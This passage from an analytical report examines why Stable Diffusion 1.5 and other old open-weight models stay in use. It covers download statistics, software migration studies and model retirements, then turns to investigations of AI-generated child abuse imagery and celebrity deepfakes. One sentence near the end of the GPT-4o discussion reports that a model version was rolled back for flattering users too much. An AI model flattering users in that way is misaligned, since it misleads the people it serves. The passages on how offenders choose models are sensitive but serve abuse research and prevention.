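### Add-ons that fit only one version

People who had trained their own versions of 1.5 had another reason to stay with it, because their training did not carry over to 2.0. DreamBooth, a method from September 2022, could teach a model a particular person or object from three to five pictures. On the day 2.0 launched, another user on the fast.ai forum lamented losing about five hours of fine-tuning on 1.5.

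The structure of a LoRA shows why the work could not carry over. A layer of the image network multiplies its input by a grid of weights, W. A LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much smaller grids:

W′ = W + BA

If the layer takes in k numbers, A must have k columns. In the layers that read the prompt, k is how many numbers the text encoder produces for each piece of text. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) gives this as 768 for versions 1.4 and 1.5, 1,024 for 2.0 and 2.1, and 2,048 for the later SDXL. A grid with 768 columns cannot modify a layer that takes in 1,024 numbers.

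Some other layers have the same shape in 1.5 and 2.0, but a LoRA for 1.5 would still not work properly there. Its adjustments are meant to be added to 1.5's weights, and Stability AI trained 2.0 from scratch, so the weights in those layers do different things.

This lock-in was still weak in November 2022, when 1.5 was five weeks old and the whole family three months old, so it can't explain much of the immediate protest. It became stronger because people kept building on the old version. The popular derivatives that *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* tested in May 2023 included one based on 1.5 and another blended from several 1.x checkpoints.

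Years later, people were still building on Stable Diffusion 1.5. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) called it the most popular choice on Civitai, "probably due to its low cost". *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that more LoRAs there used 1.5 than any other base model. A count of everything on the site favours an old model, because it includes add-ons that people made years ago and no longer use. But people were also making new ones, and users uploaded 261 LoRAs for 1.5 to the Chinese hosting site LibLib in one month in mid-2025, according to *Customization under Fire* (2026).

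### SDXL won users anyway

In July 2023 Stability AI released SDXL, which shared many of the disadvantages of 2.0. It did not work with LoRAs made for 1.5, its text encoders were arranged differently, and it needed a better computer. Podell and colleagues report that its image network has 2.6 billion weights, against 860 million for 1.5. At two bytes per weight, a common format, that is 5.2 gigabytes instead of 1.7, before counting the text encoders. An optional second model, the refiner, improved details but took up still more memory.

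People adopted SDXL anyway. By February 2024, Stability AI had counted 2,036 SDXL variants on Hugging Face from 1,417 outside developers. These figures are approximate because they depend on how people name and label their models. They also exclude models that people shared only on Civitai, which many used instead.

SDXL's advantage was that its pictures were much better. Podell and colleagues asked people to pick their favourite picture from four models:

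| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| SDXL with refiner | 48.44% |
| SDXL | 36.93% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.91% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6.71% |

The two forms of SDXL together took 85 per cent of the choices. Among people who preferred one of the older models, 54 per cent chose 1.5 and 46 per cent chose 2.1. This split helps explain why 2.1 had failed, since it was no better than 1.5, though not much worse, and switching meant learning new prompts and giving up old add-ons.

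The study has weaknesses as evidence about users. Stability AI ran it on its own product, and first choices reveal little about how the losing models compare with each other. It also tested the original 1.5, although many people were by then using fine-tuned derivatives that made better pictures. Those derivatives, though, would make 2.1 even less attractive by comparison.

SDXL also seems to have been less explicit than 1.5. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* reports a significant improvement in safety, especially for sexual content, but its explanation is speculative because Stability AI had not disclosed how it trained the model. Podell and colleagues say only that they used "an internal dataset". SDXL therefore shows that a model with less explicit output can win users, but it doesn't show that a model trained on heavily filtered data can.

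### Stable Diffusion 3

When Stability AI published the first Stable Diffusion 3 weights in June 2024, users shared generated pictures of people with tangled or missing limbs, and many blamed the filtering of the training data. Users also disliked the licence. As with 2.0, Stability AI had changed the design as well as the data, so the pictures alone can't show whether filtering caused the deformities.

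Users who were disappointed in a new Stability AI model soon had an alternative. Members of the original Stable Diffusion team founded Black Forest Labs, which, as Willison describes, makes a family of image models called Flux and published the weights of two of them in 2024. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* put Flux's share at only 13 per cent that December and estimated that training one LoRA for it took about five hours. Users could try Flux for better pictures of people or stay with 1.5, which needed less computing.

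### Did the filtering cause the rejection?

Many people say that users left simply because Stability AI took the sexual images out of 2.0. The most striking figures supporting this account come from Kamachee and colleagues, who counted search hits for sexual content associated with each family of models. They found at least 179,345 for the 1.x versions, more than 300,000 for SDXL and 128 for the 2.x versions. They caution that other differences between the versions may have contributed.

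A model that hardly anyone uses will produce few hits of any kind, so we can't tell from the 128 hits alone whether people avoided Stable Diffusion 2.x because of its filter or because they had no use for it at all. We would also need to know whether 2.x was rarer in sexual content than in ordinary content. Kamachee and colleagues make this comparison for video models. The Wan 2.x models accounted for 40 per cent of the hits on sexual forums on Reddit and 16 per cent on ordinary ones, so they were about two and a half times as prominent in sexual content.

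It helps to take the possible causes one at a time and check them against more than one version:

| Possible cause | 2.0 | 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sexual content than 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for undisclosed reasons |
| Worse pictures of people | Yes, by Stability AI's account | Partly fixed | No |
| Old prompts stop working | Yes | Partly fixed | Encoders changed again |
| Old add-ons stop working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
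| Much larger image network | No | No | Yes |
| Clearly better pictures overall | Disputed | No | Yes |

Hardware is the easiest explanation to rule out for why people stayed with 1.5 when 2.0 came out. The image network in 2.0 had 865 million weights, only 5 million more than 1.5's, although its text encoder was larger and its higher-resolution pictures took more computation. Hardware is a much better explanation of why some people stayed with 1.5 after SDXL came out.

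SDXL won users despite incompatible add-ons and less explicit output, so those problems evidently did not rule out adoption either. They may still have been enough to keep users from adopting 2.0 and 2.1, which offered much less in return.

The effect of the filter itself is harder to isolate, partly because it did two things. It removed sexual pictures, as Stability AI intended, though some users wanted them. It also unintentionally damaged ordinary pictures of people. A more accurate classifier could fix that damage but would not help users who wanted sexual pictures.

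Version 2.1 comes closest to testing whether strict filtering was the only problem, because Stability AI loosened the filter and kept the encoder. If it had been, 2.1 should have brought many people back, and there is little sign that it did. However, most of 2.1's training had still used the strictly filtered images, and it came out after users had tried 2.0 and complained about it. A proper test would let users choose between two models that differ only in whether their training images were filtered. Creţu and colleagues trained pairs of models like this but measured what the models could draw, not which one people preferred.

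The filter probably contributed to the rejection. Stability AI linked it to the poorer pictures of people, and protesters said they objected to losing the sexual ones. But the encoder caused the loss of artist styles, and version 2.1 gave ordinary users little reason to switch even after the company relaxed the filter. The case suggests that a successor has to be clearly better at what most people want before they will accept the trouble of switching. It doesn't show that users will reject any filtered successor.

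Even then, the gain in safety may be smaller than it looks. SDXL was less explicit than 1.5 when Stability AI released it, yet Kamachee and colleagues found more sexual content associated with SDXL than with the whole 1.x family. Once people liked the model enough to build on it, they could train it to produce the explicit content it lacked.

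## What download counts and software projects show about replacement

People kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5 after several successors had come out, but one model's history can't show whether this is typical. Download counts, traffic records from services that run models for other people, and the code of programs that depend on models all cover far more models. These sources differ widely on how quickly people appear to leave old versions, partly because they capture different users.

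### How Hugging Face counts a download

A model's page can hold dozens of files, so Hugging Face counts only requests for certain "query files", according to its *Models Download Stats*. For most models the query file is config.json, a small text file that describes the model's structure. HEAD requests, which fetch information about a file but not the file itself, also count. A program that already has the weights on disk may therefore add to the count just by checking whether config.json has changed.

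Hugging Face has a special rule for image generators in its own "diffusers" format. It counts requests for the index file and for any weights files at the top level of the page, the latter because many people download them by hand. Someone who downloads two versions of the weights from there adds two to the count. For GGUF, the format for quantized models, the site counts every file, so copying a page with ten quantized versions adds ten.

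The site counts downloads on its own servers and collects nothing from the user, so the published number doesn't distinguish people from scripts. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its automated tests download OPT-125M, a small old model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. Developers run such tests whenever they change the code, often on a machine with an empty cache. A project that ran its tests 200 times a day would produce 73,000 downloads a year, though nobody had chosen the model.

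Download counts can understate use by as much as they overstate it. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that a company can download a model once, keep it on its own machines and never contact Hugging Face again. Cloud services also store their own copies, and Hugging Face's counts exclude downloads from other sites.

The most-downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, gives an idea of how much downloading is automated. It turns sentences into numbers for search engines and similar programs. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's mid-year report, puts its downloads at 1.55 billion in seven months, or about 85 a second. Very few of those can come from people deciding which model to use.

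According to the same summary, none of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026, and 13 dated from 2022. Some of the 13 may be older, because Hugging Face gives a single date to every model uploaded before it began recording dates, as *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* explains. A small model built into thousands of automated systems can stay among the most downloaded for years after people stop choosing it for new work, so these counts are weaker evidence that old models last than they appear.

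Even the all-time download count is unreliable. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who recorded these counts daily reported that some had fallen.

### Correcting the counts

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal records, which let them count at most one download per user per day. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. This left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025.

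Old models still had a disproportionate share of downloads, which the researchers attributed to outdated software that keeps loading them. They therefore counted a download in their main rankings only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They reasoned that a better or more efficient version usually appears within a year, so most later downloads are automatic.

That makes sense for finding out which new models are popular, but it is a poor way to measure how long old ones stay in use, because it assumes the answer. It excludes deliberate downloads of a three-year-old image generator along with downloads by test scripts.

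The data also cover only models that were still public at the time of collection. If a publisher deletes a model's page, the model's past downloads disappear from the record too, so the data leave out withdrawn models.

### Shares for image models

Two pages with copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, were in the top ten of the ranking for models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025. They counted as new because other people had uploaded them during that year, after Runway withdrew the original.

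| Page | Share of downloads | Downloads that the share refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, re-upload | 2.4% | Models uploaded August 2024 to August 2025 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, "archive" re-upload | 1.1% | The same |
| Text encoders for Flux | 1.2% | The same |
| SDXL base model | 1.4% | All models since June 2020, first year of each only |

Together the two copies had a 3.5 per cent share, more than DeepSeek-R1, which led the list with 2.8 per cent. Their share was also almost three times that of the Flux text encoders, a package of files that people need to run Flux in some programs.

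Much of this could still be automatic. When the original page disappeared, many people whose scripts loaded 1.5 from it may have switched to the address of a copy. Those scripts would then have downloaded the copy automatically from its first day. The one-year rule works only if automatic downloads take time to build up, which isn't the case when someone re-uploads a popular old model.

The figures also don't show whether 1.5 was ahead of its successors. The SDXL share compares downloads from that model's first year, which ended in mid-2024, with five years of downloads of everything else. The Flux figure leaves out the pages with the Flux models themselves. Many hobbyists also get their models from Civitai, whose downloads aren't included. The ranking does show that a great many computers were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost three years after its release.

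Recent download counts are better for language models than for image generators. Lambert and Brand leave image generators out of their 2026 figures, so we can't tell from them whether newer image models have since overtaken 1.5.

A finding by Longpre and colleagues may help explain why it has stayed in use. The average size of a downloaded model grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. They infer that a few powerful users have moved to enormous models while most people's computing power has risen modestly. The small models inside automated systems also hold the median down. Still, if most people's hardware has changed little, an image network of 860 million weights is about as convenient now as it was in 2022.

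### Shares for language models

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 prominent open-weight language models. Their totals for 23 May 2026 allow comparisons between older and newer models from the same developer and of about the same size:

| Older model | Downloads | Newer model | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 58.7 million | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 31.3 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 21.6 million | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 11.9 million |
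| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 133.8 million | Qwen3 8B | 63.0 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.8 million |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 42.9 million | Qwen3 0.6B | 108 million |

In four of the five pairs, the older model has more downloads, but these are running totals and the older model had a head start. In the fifth pair, the successor has more downloads despite starting later. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, is among the ten most-downloaded models in three size classes, while Llama 4, released in April 2025, isn't in the top ten in any size class.

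To deal with the head start, Lambert and Brand propose comparing models at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads model m has received t days after release, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest number that models in the same size class b had reached at that age. A score of 2 means twice as many downloads as the tenth-placed model. MiniMax's M2.1 scored 4.16 after a week but 0.78 after 90 days, so its early popularity didn't last. The score is a fairer way to compare launches, but it can't show people leaving an old model, because D is a running total and the comparison ends a year after release.

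Total downloads of all Llama models rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026, an increase of 152 million in six months. Meta released very little during that time, so most of these downloads must have been of models that were already out. Alibaba's Qwen models were downloaded 153.6 million times in February 2026 alone, slightly more than Llama models were in those six months.

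Llama had therefore lost its lead even though its downloads had not fallen. Cumulative downloads of all the models Lambert and Brand track grew sixfold in the year to March 2026. In a market growing that fast, an old version's share can collapse while the number of people downloading it stays the same or rises. That number matters more than the share when assessing the risk from an old version, because other people's downloads of different models don't hinder someone who wants to misuse it.

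New derivatives are probably a better sign of what people choose, because somebody has to decide to make each one. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 per cent by February 2026, while Qwen's reached 69 per cent. Developers starting something new had mostly moved on from Meta's Llama models, though some still used them.

These totals depend heavily on how downloads are counted. AI World reported more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in a single year, using the public dashboard that accompanies the study by Longpre and colleagues. Lambert and Brand reported fewer downloads for all Llama models combined over more than two years. The dashboard counts repeated downloads by the same user, whereas Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the older part of their data. Because the methods differ, trends within one dataset are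 more reliable than comparisons between datasets.

### Traffic through a routing service

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models, records how many tokens each model processes. Its figures therefore measure how much models are used rather than how often they are downloaded, and they show much faster turnover.

Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. Two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, took as much as 75.6 per cent of the traffic in June 2025, but DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1 per cent by January 2026. A model that Xiaomi had released the month before then had 27.2 per cent.

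Meta's zero means only that no Llama model was in the top ten, because OpenRouter supplied figures for just the ten most-used open models each month. Several Llama models could each have ranked just below that. Even so, Llama fell very fast, from over a third of the traffic to below tenth place in seven months, and its downloads on Hugging Face kept climbing for at least half a year afterwards.

Lambert and Brand argue that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. Both measures show the broad shift from American to Chinese models, but the correlation is much weaker for old versions. Llama, for example, looks replaced in the OpenRouter figures but thriving in the download totals.

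Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter but decided against it. They thought its range of models and customers was too limited, and its figures were skewed towards models that people can't reach through another service. Switching models is also easiest on OpenRouter, because a customer only has to change the model's name in a request, without downloading anything, buying a graphics card or replacing a collection of LoRAs. Misusers are probably rare among these customers, since they have good reason to avoid a company that can see their requests.

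The OpenRouter figures are therefore best read as a measure of how fast people switch models when switching takes almost no effort. Under those conditions, a better model can replace an old one within months, even though the old files are still available.

### Software projects add models and rarely swap them

Programs that have a model built in are harder to change. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) studied 4,988 releases of 323 GitHub projects that load models from Hugging Face. They wrote a program to list the models loaded in each release's code, then compared each release with the next.

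Suppose one release loads model A in two places and models B and C in one place each, and the next loads A, B, D and E once each. The researchers would record two additions (D and E) and two removals (C and one use of A). They counted an addition and a removal as a migration only if the developer made both in the same file at the same time, and the code or accompanying message showed that one model was meant to replace the other.

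For comparison, they did the same for libraries, the packages of other people's code that the projects rely on. They started from each project's first release that used a model, which left 2,814 transitions between releases in 310 of the projects.

| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions with at least one change | 406 (14.4%) | 1,073 (38.1%) |
| Total changes | 1,426 | 14,413 |
| Additions | 88.6% | 37.6% |
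| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Migrations to a different model or library | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Updates to a newer version | No such category | 38.9% |

Model changes were a little over a third as common as library changes, and nearly nine in ten model changes were additions. Only 25 of the 2,814 transitions included a migration.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to old versions. When developers change the libraries they use, they most often move to a newer version of the same library. A new version of a model usually has a new name and its own page, so the equivalent move would be counted as a migration, and there were only 44 of those. The strict definition probably misses some replacements that developers made in two steps. But even if every removal had been one step of a replacement, replacements would make up only 11 per cent of the changes.

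Projects therefore tended to collect models. Among lines of development whose number of models grew, the median one ended with twice as many as it started with. Additions became more common as projects matured, with 8 per cent of them made in the first sixth of a project's recorded life and 22.5 per cent in the last. Developers added bert-base-uncased, a version of Google's 2018 model BERT, more often than any other model.

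Developers gave a reason for only 23 per cent of the changes. The most common reason, given for 37 per cent of the explained changes, was to make the program do something new, such as generate images or remove backgrounds. Testing accounted for 33 per cent. One project, for example, added models to check that it split text correctly in nine African languages. A model used in an automated test can be downloaded each time the test runs, which may be why some old models are high in the Hugging Face rankings.

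Developers sometimes replaced a model for reasons other than better performance. One project swapped a speech-recognition model for a tiny version with random weights, because it only needed to check that the code ran. Another moved to a model that didn't require users to accept a licence agreement and log in.

The study left out projects with no release since the start of 2025, which probably makes old models seem shorter-lived than they are, because an abandoned program keeps loading whatever model its last release named. Other features of the study make the accumulation of models look more worrying than it is. An "addition" can mean that a program uses a model it already had in one more place, and many of the projects are toolkits that support a range of models on purpose, so removing one would annoy users. The method also misses programs in which the user picks the model file, as in most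 popular programs for running Stable Diffusion. An old model stays usable in those programs as long as they can still open its file.

### When a provider switches the old model off

Developers can't keep using an old version of a hosted model, because every request to it fails from the shutdown date. To study how developers responded, Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that moved a program away from a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model.

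Kim found 3,933 such changes for models that had been shut down, and 72 per cent of them came after the shutdown date. Two people read a sample of 300 changes from the wider search and judged 62 per cent to be genuine migrations. Most of the rest were edits to lists of models or documentation. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, and correcting for this raises the estimated share of migrations that came after the shutdown to 82 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 79 to 84. The median change in the full set came 39 days after the model had stopped working.

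The 82 per cent figure probably includes programs that never broke. The readers classed 40 per cent of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product. Another 45 per cent looked like planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14 per cent were tidying up. Some developers had probably stopped using the model earlier and only later deleted its name. On these figures, about a third of all migrations were emergency repairs.

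Developers who had more warning were more likely to move in time. Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice, and 89 per cent of the migrations from its models were late. OpenAI gave a full year before closing its Assistants API, an interface for building chatbots, and there the figure was 13 per cent. Across the retirements with a known notice period, Kim estimates that

odds of a late migration ∝ N^(−1.36)

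where N is the number of days' notice. Doubling the notice multiplies the odds by 2^(−1.36), or about 0.39. If 90 per cent of developers would have been late, the odds are 9 to 1, and doubling the notice brings them down to 3.5 to 1, which still leaves 78 per cent late.

The relationship has exceptions. OpenAI gave six months' notice for one version of GPT-4 that could read images, and 97 per cent of migrations away from it were late. The Assistants API is also unusual. Leaving it means rewriting part of the program, so developers had to plan ahead whatever the deadline.

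Only 8 per cent of the migrations that named a new model went to a different provider, and most went to the successor that the original provider recommended. A company that shuts down a hosted model can therefore expect to move most of its remaining customers to a safer one, if it offers one as the replacement. The move was hardest for people who had fine-tuned the old model. Their fine-tuning didn't work with the replacement, so they added a median of 693 lines of code, compared with 6 for programs that only sent prompts. LoRAs made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 didn't work with SDXL either, but nobody could make their owners switch.

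### What the contrast suggests about forced and voluntary change

Kim's 82 per cent can't be compared with the 14.4 per cent of Banyongrakkul and colleagues. Banyongrakkul and colleagues counted how many pairs of releases included a change of model, while Kim looked up the dates of changes that had already happened. Neither study measured the share of an old model's users who eventually leave it.

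A made-up example combines these findings. Suppose that 1,000 programs use an old hosted model and that 600 of them eventually migrate, 82 per cent of these after the shutdown. Then 108 migrate before the shutdown, 492 migrate after it and 400 never do. Use of the old model falls to zero on the shutdown date, although 892 programs haven't migrated. If the model had open weights and the publisher had merely announced a successor, all 892 could have kept using it.

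Those 108 moved under the threat of a shutdown. People who use an open-weight model face no such threat, so even fewer of them would probably move just because the publisher recommends it. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found a low rate of migration, which is consistent with this. Together the studies suggest that most developers keep using a working model until something forces them to change it.

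OpenRouter is the main evidence against such a strong claim, since its customers left Llama within months and no shutdown explains why. Many of them may have been individuals or small teams looking for the best current model, and they could switch in seconds. Users seem to replace a model by choice quickly when switching is easy and the successor is clearly better, but slowly when the model is part of a working system.

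The samples limit how widely these findings apply. Banyongrakkul and colleagues studied mature projects with regular releases, while most of Kim's programs did little more than send prompts to a provider. Kim's sample also includes only developers who named the retired model when they recorded the change, so it largely misses programs whose owners gave up after the shutdown. Neither study covers people who want to misuse a model.

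Some people also grow attached to a particular version. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and put it back after users objected. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and found that many of their writers didn't regard the newer model as a replacement. They valued how GPT-4o behaved in conversation and what they had built up with it over time. People who post under such a hashtag aren't typical, so the posts can't show how many users felt this way, but they do show that not everyone accepts a more capable successor as a substitute. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o despite their objections because it hosted the model. Had it published the weights, anyone with powerful enough hardware could have kept GPT-4o running,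 including the April 2025 version that OpenAI rolled back for flattering users too much.

### Research that nobody can run again

The permanence of published weights also has a clear benefit, which researchers who relied on hosted models now have to do without. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 language technology papers published since 2018. They used a language model to list the AI models in each paper and compared the list with retirement dates published by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

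Of these papers, 20,575 used at least one closed model from the three companies. By June 2026, providers had shut down at least one of the models used in 7,067 of them, or 34.3 per cent. For 1,348 papers, providers had shut down every such model, so nobody can repeat that part of the work through an official service. The share of papers affected will grow, because 71.6 per cent of the papers used at least one model that its provider had already shut down or marked for retirement.

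Dong and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, since they couldn't match vague names such as "ChatGPT" to a particular version. The figures may also be partly overstated, because only 14 per cent of the mentions of closed models included an exact version. Where only "GPT-4" was named, the researchers used the retirement date for the whole family, although the version tested may have had a different one.

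A paper's conclusion may still be right after the model it studied is lost. If the conclusion is about language models in general, other researchers can test it on a newer one. But if they get a different result, they can't tell whether the original finding was mistaken or the models differ. A conclusion about one particular model, such as how often GPT-4 gave biased answers, can no longer be tested once that model is gone.

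Dong and colleagues found 22,883 papers that used open-weight models. In principle, anyone with a copy of the same weights can rerun those experiments.

Safety research also benefits when old versions stay available. Creţu and colleagues needed a model older than the character for their Pokémon test in 2025, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 was still available. Anyone checking whether a filtered successor is safer also needs the old version for comparison.

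To repeat an experiment, researchers need access to only one intact copy of the old model, not a public download. A university or national archive could hold that copy and check who asks for it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, as Kim notes, but outside researchers benefit only if they can run them. For an archive to be useful, papers would also need to identify exactly which model they used. According to Dong and colleagues, 19 per cent of the mentions of open-weight models omitted the model's size.

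## Which model versions turn up in investigations of abuse

Download counts don't separate abusers from other users, so to find out which versions people use for abuse, investigators have examined the images offenders share, their posts on closed forums, and openly published add-ons. Most of this work concerns CSAM made with image generators. Such material can harm real children even if the abuse it shows never happened. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, point out that offenders may train a model on real abuse images or edit pictures of real children.

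### The first findings

In June 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online harms, and Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, published *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023). The report found that people were making CSAM with the same open models and techniques that hobbyists had developed for adult pornography. Stable Diffusion 1.5, then eight months old, was widely used for this.

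In a sample of online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse, less than 1 per cent of the CSAM files were photorealistic AI images. When Thorn later repeated the analysis, the share was still around 1 per cent, but 82.8 per cent of the AI images looked photorealistic, up from about 66 per cent in the first sample. More realistic images are harder to recognise as AI-generated, so the later count may have missed more of them.

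### Illegal images in the training data

That autumn the Stanford group investigated whether Stable Diffusion's training data contained CSAM, and reported the results in Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The data came from LAION-5B, which contains links to about 5.8 billion images on the web rather than the images themselves. Each link comes with a caption and a score estimating how likely the image is to be explicit.

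Thiel described the search in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. It combined several methods:

1. The researchers sent the links with the highest explicitness scores to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with known CSAM. Unlike the hashes that identify exact copies of a file, its fingerprints can still match after small changes to a picture.
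2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, checked the matches.
3. The researchers used the confirmed matches to find similar images elsewhere in the dataset. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
4. A program made by Thorn looked for abuse images that nobody had catalogued yet, and the Canadian Centre checked its strongest results.
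5. The researchers compared exact hashes listed in LAION-5B with a database of known CSAM.

The Stanford Internet Observatory's researchers did not view any of the images themselves. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected child abuse images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. The other 2,218 weren't necessarily mistakes, because the Canadian Centre confirmed matches only where it could, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

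The true number was probably higher. PhotoDNA accepted five requests a second by default, so checking all 5.8 billion links would have taken about 37 years. The researchers could therefore check only a small part of the dataset, and about 30 per cent of the links they did check no longer worked. If the missing images were as likely to be CSAM as the others, the original total would have been about 1.4 times the number found. But websites are more likely to remove CSAM than ordinary pictures, and Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times the number found.

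Most of the CSAM found had explicitness scores above 90 per cent. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion models included images with scores that high, but Stability AI's filter for version 2.0 discarded anything above 10 per cent, so it should have excluded most of the illegal images found. This evidence is limited because the researchers started with the highest-scoring images and so were most likely to find CSAM there.

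It is also unclear how much these images contributed to what version 1.5 can do. The 3,226 suspected images are about one in 1.8 million of those in LAION-5B, and the model was trained on only part of that dataset. Its training data also included many pictures of adult sexual activity and many ordinary pictures of children, and Thiel blamed all three kinds of image together.

### The call to stop distributing 1.5

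Thiel recommended that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 be deprecated (declared obsolete) unless someone had added safeguards to them, and that their distribution stop where feasible. The recommendation covered the original model and its derivatives, of which Thiel estimated there were probably thousands.

Thiel wanted ordinary hosting sites to stop offering these models, but that would not recall existing copies. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre told the Associated Press, because many people already had the model on their own computers. *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) quotes the Stanford report as calling version 1.5 "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery". This claim covers sexual images in general, most of them probably of adults, so it doesn't by itself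 establish which model offenders against children preferred.

LAION took its dataset offline almost immediately. Thiel thought the models trained on it did most of the harm, but at the end of December 2023 knew of no hosting site that had removed them. Runway did not remove version 1.5 from Hugging Face until August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

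Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, told Forbes that Runway, not Stability AI, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5 (*Stable Diffusion 1.5 Was Trained On Illegal Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2023). Stability AI told the Associated Press that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion and that, since taking over development, it had removed unsafe images before training.

Stability AI was right about who had published the weights, but its reply did not address the copies of 1.5 already in use. Thiel told Forbes that other versions could also produce some explicit images, though 1.5 was the most problematic.

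### Whether 1.5 still leads

A year later, Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* still ranked 1.5 as the most popular base model among offenders dedicated to the sexual abuse of children. Thorn wrote the case study for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidelines for the industry. The offenders mostly used derivatives that hobbyists had trained further on adult pornography, and some added LoRAs trained on CSAM.

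Thorn's finding that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the "most popular" model is the clearest evidence that an old version stayed in harmful use after its successors came out. At the time, Stable Diffusion 2.0 was two years old and SDXL more than one. But Thorn did not publish the share of images made with each model, so "most popular" could mean 35 per cent or 90 per cent. Thorn had also co-written the June 2023 report and advised campaigners who wanted 1.5 taken down. That doesn't make the finding wrong, and Thorn cites similar observations by CameraForensics, a company that analyses images for investigators, but figures that outsiders could check would make it more convincing.

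In 2024, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds CSAM online and works to get it removed, was already tracking a move to newer and better versions of open image generators (*AI CSAM Report Update*, 2024). This needn't contradict Thorn. Newer models can gain users while an old one remains the most used, and a "newer version" could itself be a recent derivative of 1.5.

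By 2026 the IWF was describing open models in general as offenders' "tool of choice", though its account of how they make images did not rank individual versions. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) says offenders prefer these models because they run on the offender's own computer, accept any request, and have no moderator watching. Some dark-web forums warn members against hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and a few ban people who use them, because a provider might record what they do and help the police identify them. On one forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on offer, some made to depict identifiable children.

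For video, newer models have taken over. The IWF identified 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that several open video generators released in 2025 immediately became popular with offenders. Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes still pictures, so it can't explain the rise by itself, but it may still contribute because some offenders turn still pictures into videos.

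The IWF's figures also allow a rough estimate of what happened to still images:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Images and videos assessed as criminal | About 7,000 | 8,029 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Still images, by subtraction | About 7,000 | About 4,600 |

On this estimate, still images fell by about a third while the total rose. The analysts had the impression that producers were moving from still images to video, which would be consistent with the fall, but the IWF does not record this shift and warns that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look. Any such fall was short-lived. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

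None of these totals is broken down by model. Thorn's ranking may remain accurate for still images, or a newer model may have overtaken 1.5 since 2024. The IWF's published counts can't show which, because the number of images could rise in either case.

### Deepfake models and the arrival of Flux

Models that depict real adults are easier to study because many are shared openly. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected details of every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader. They found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four in five were tagged as LoRAs. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

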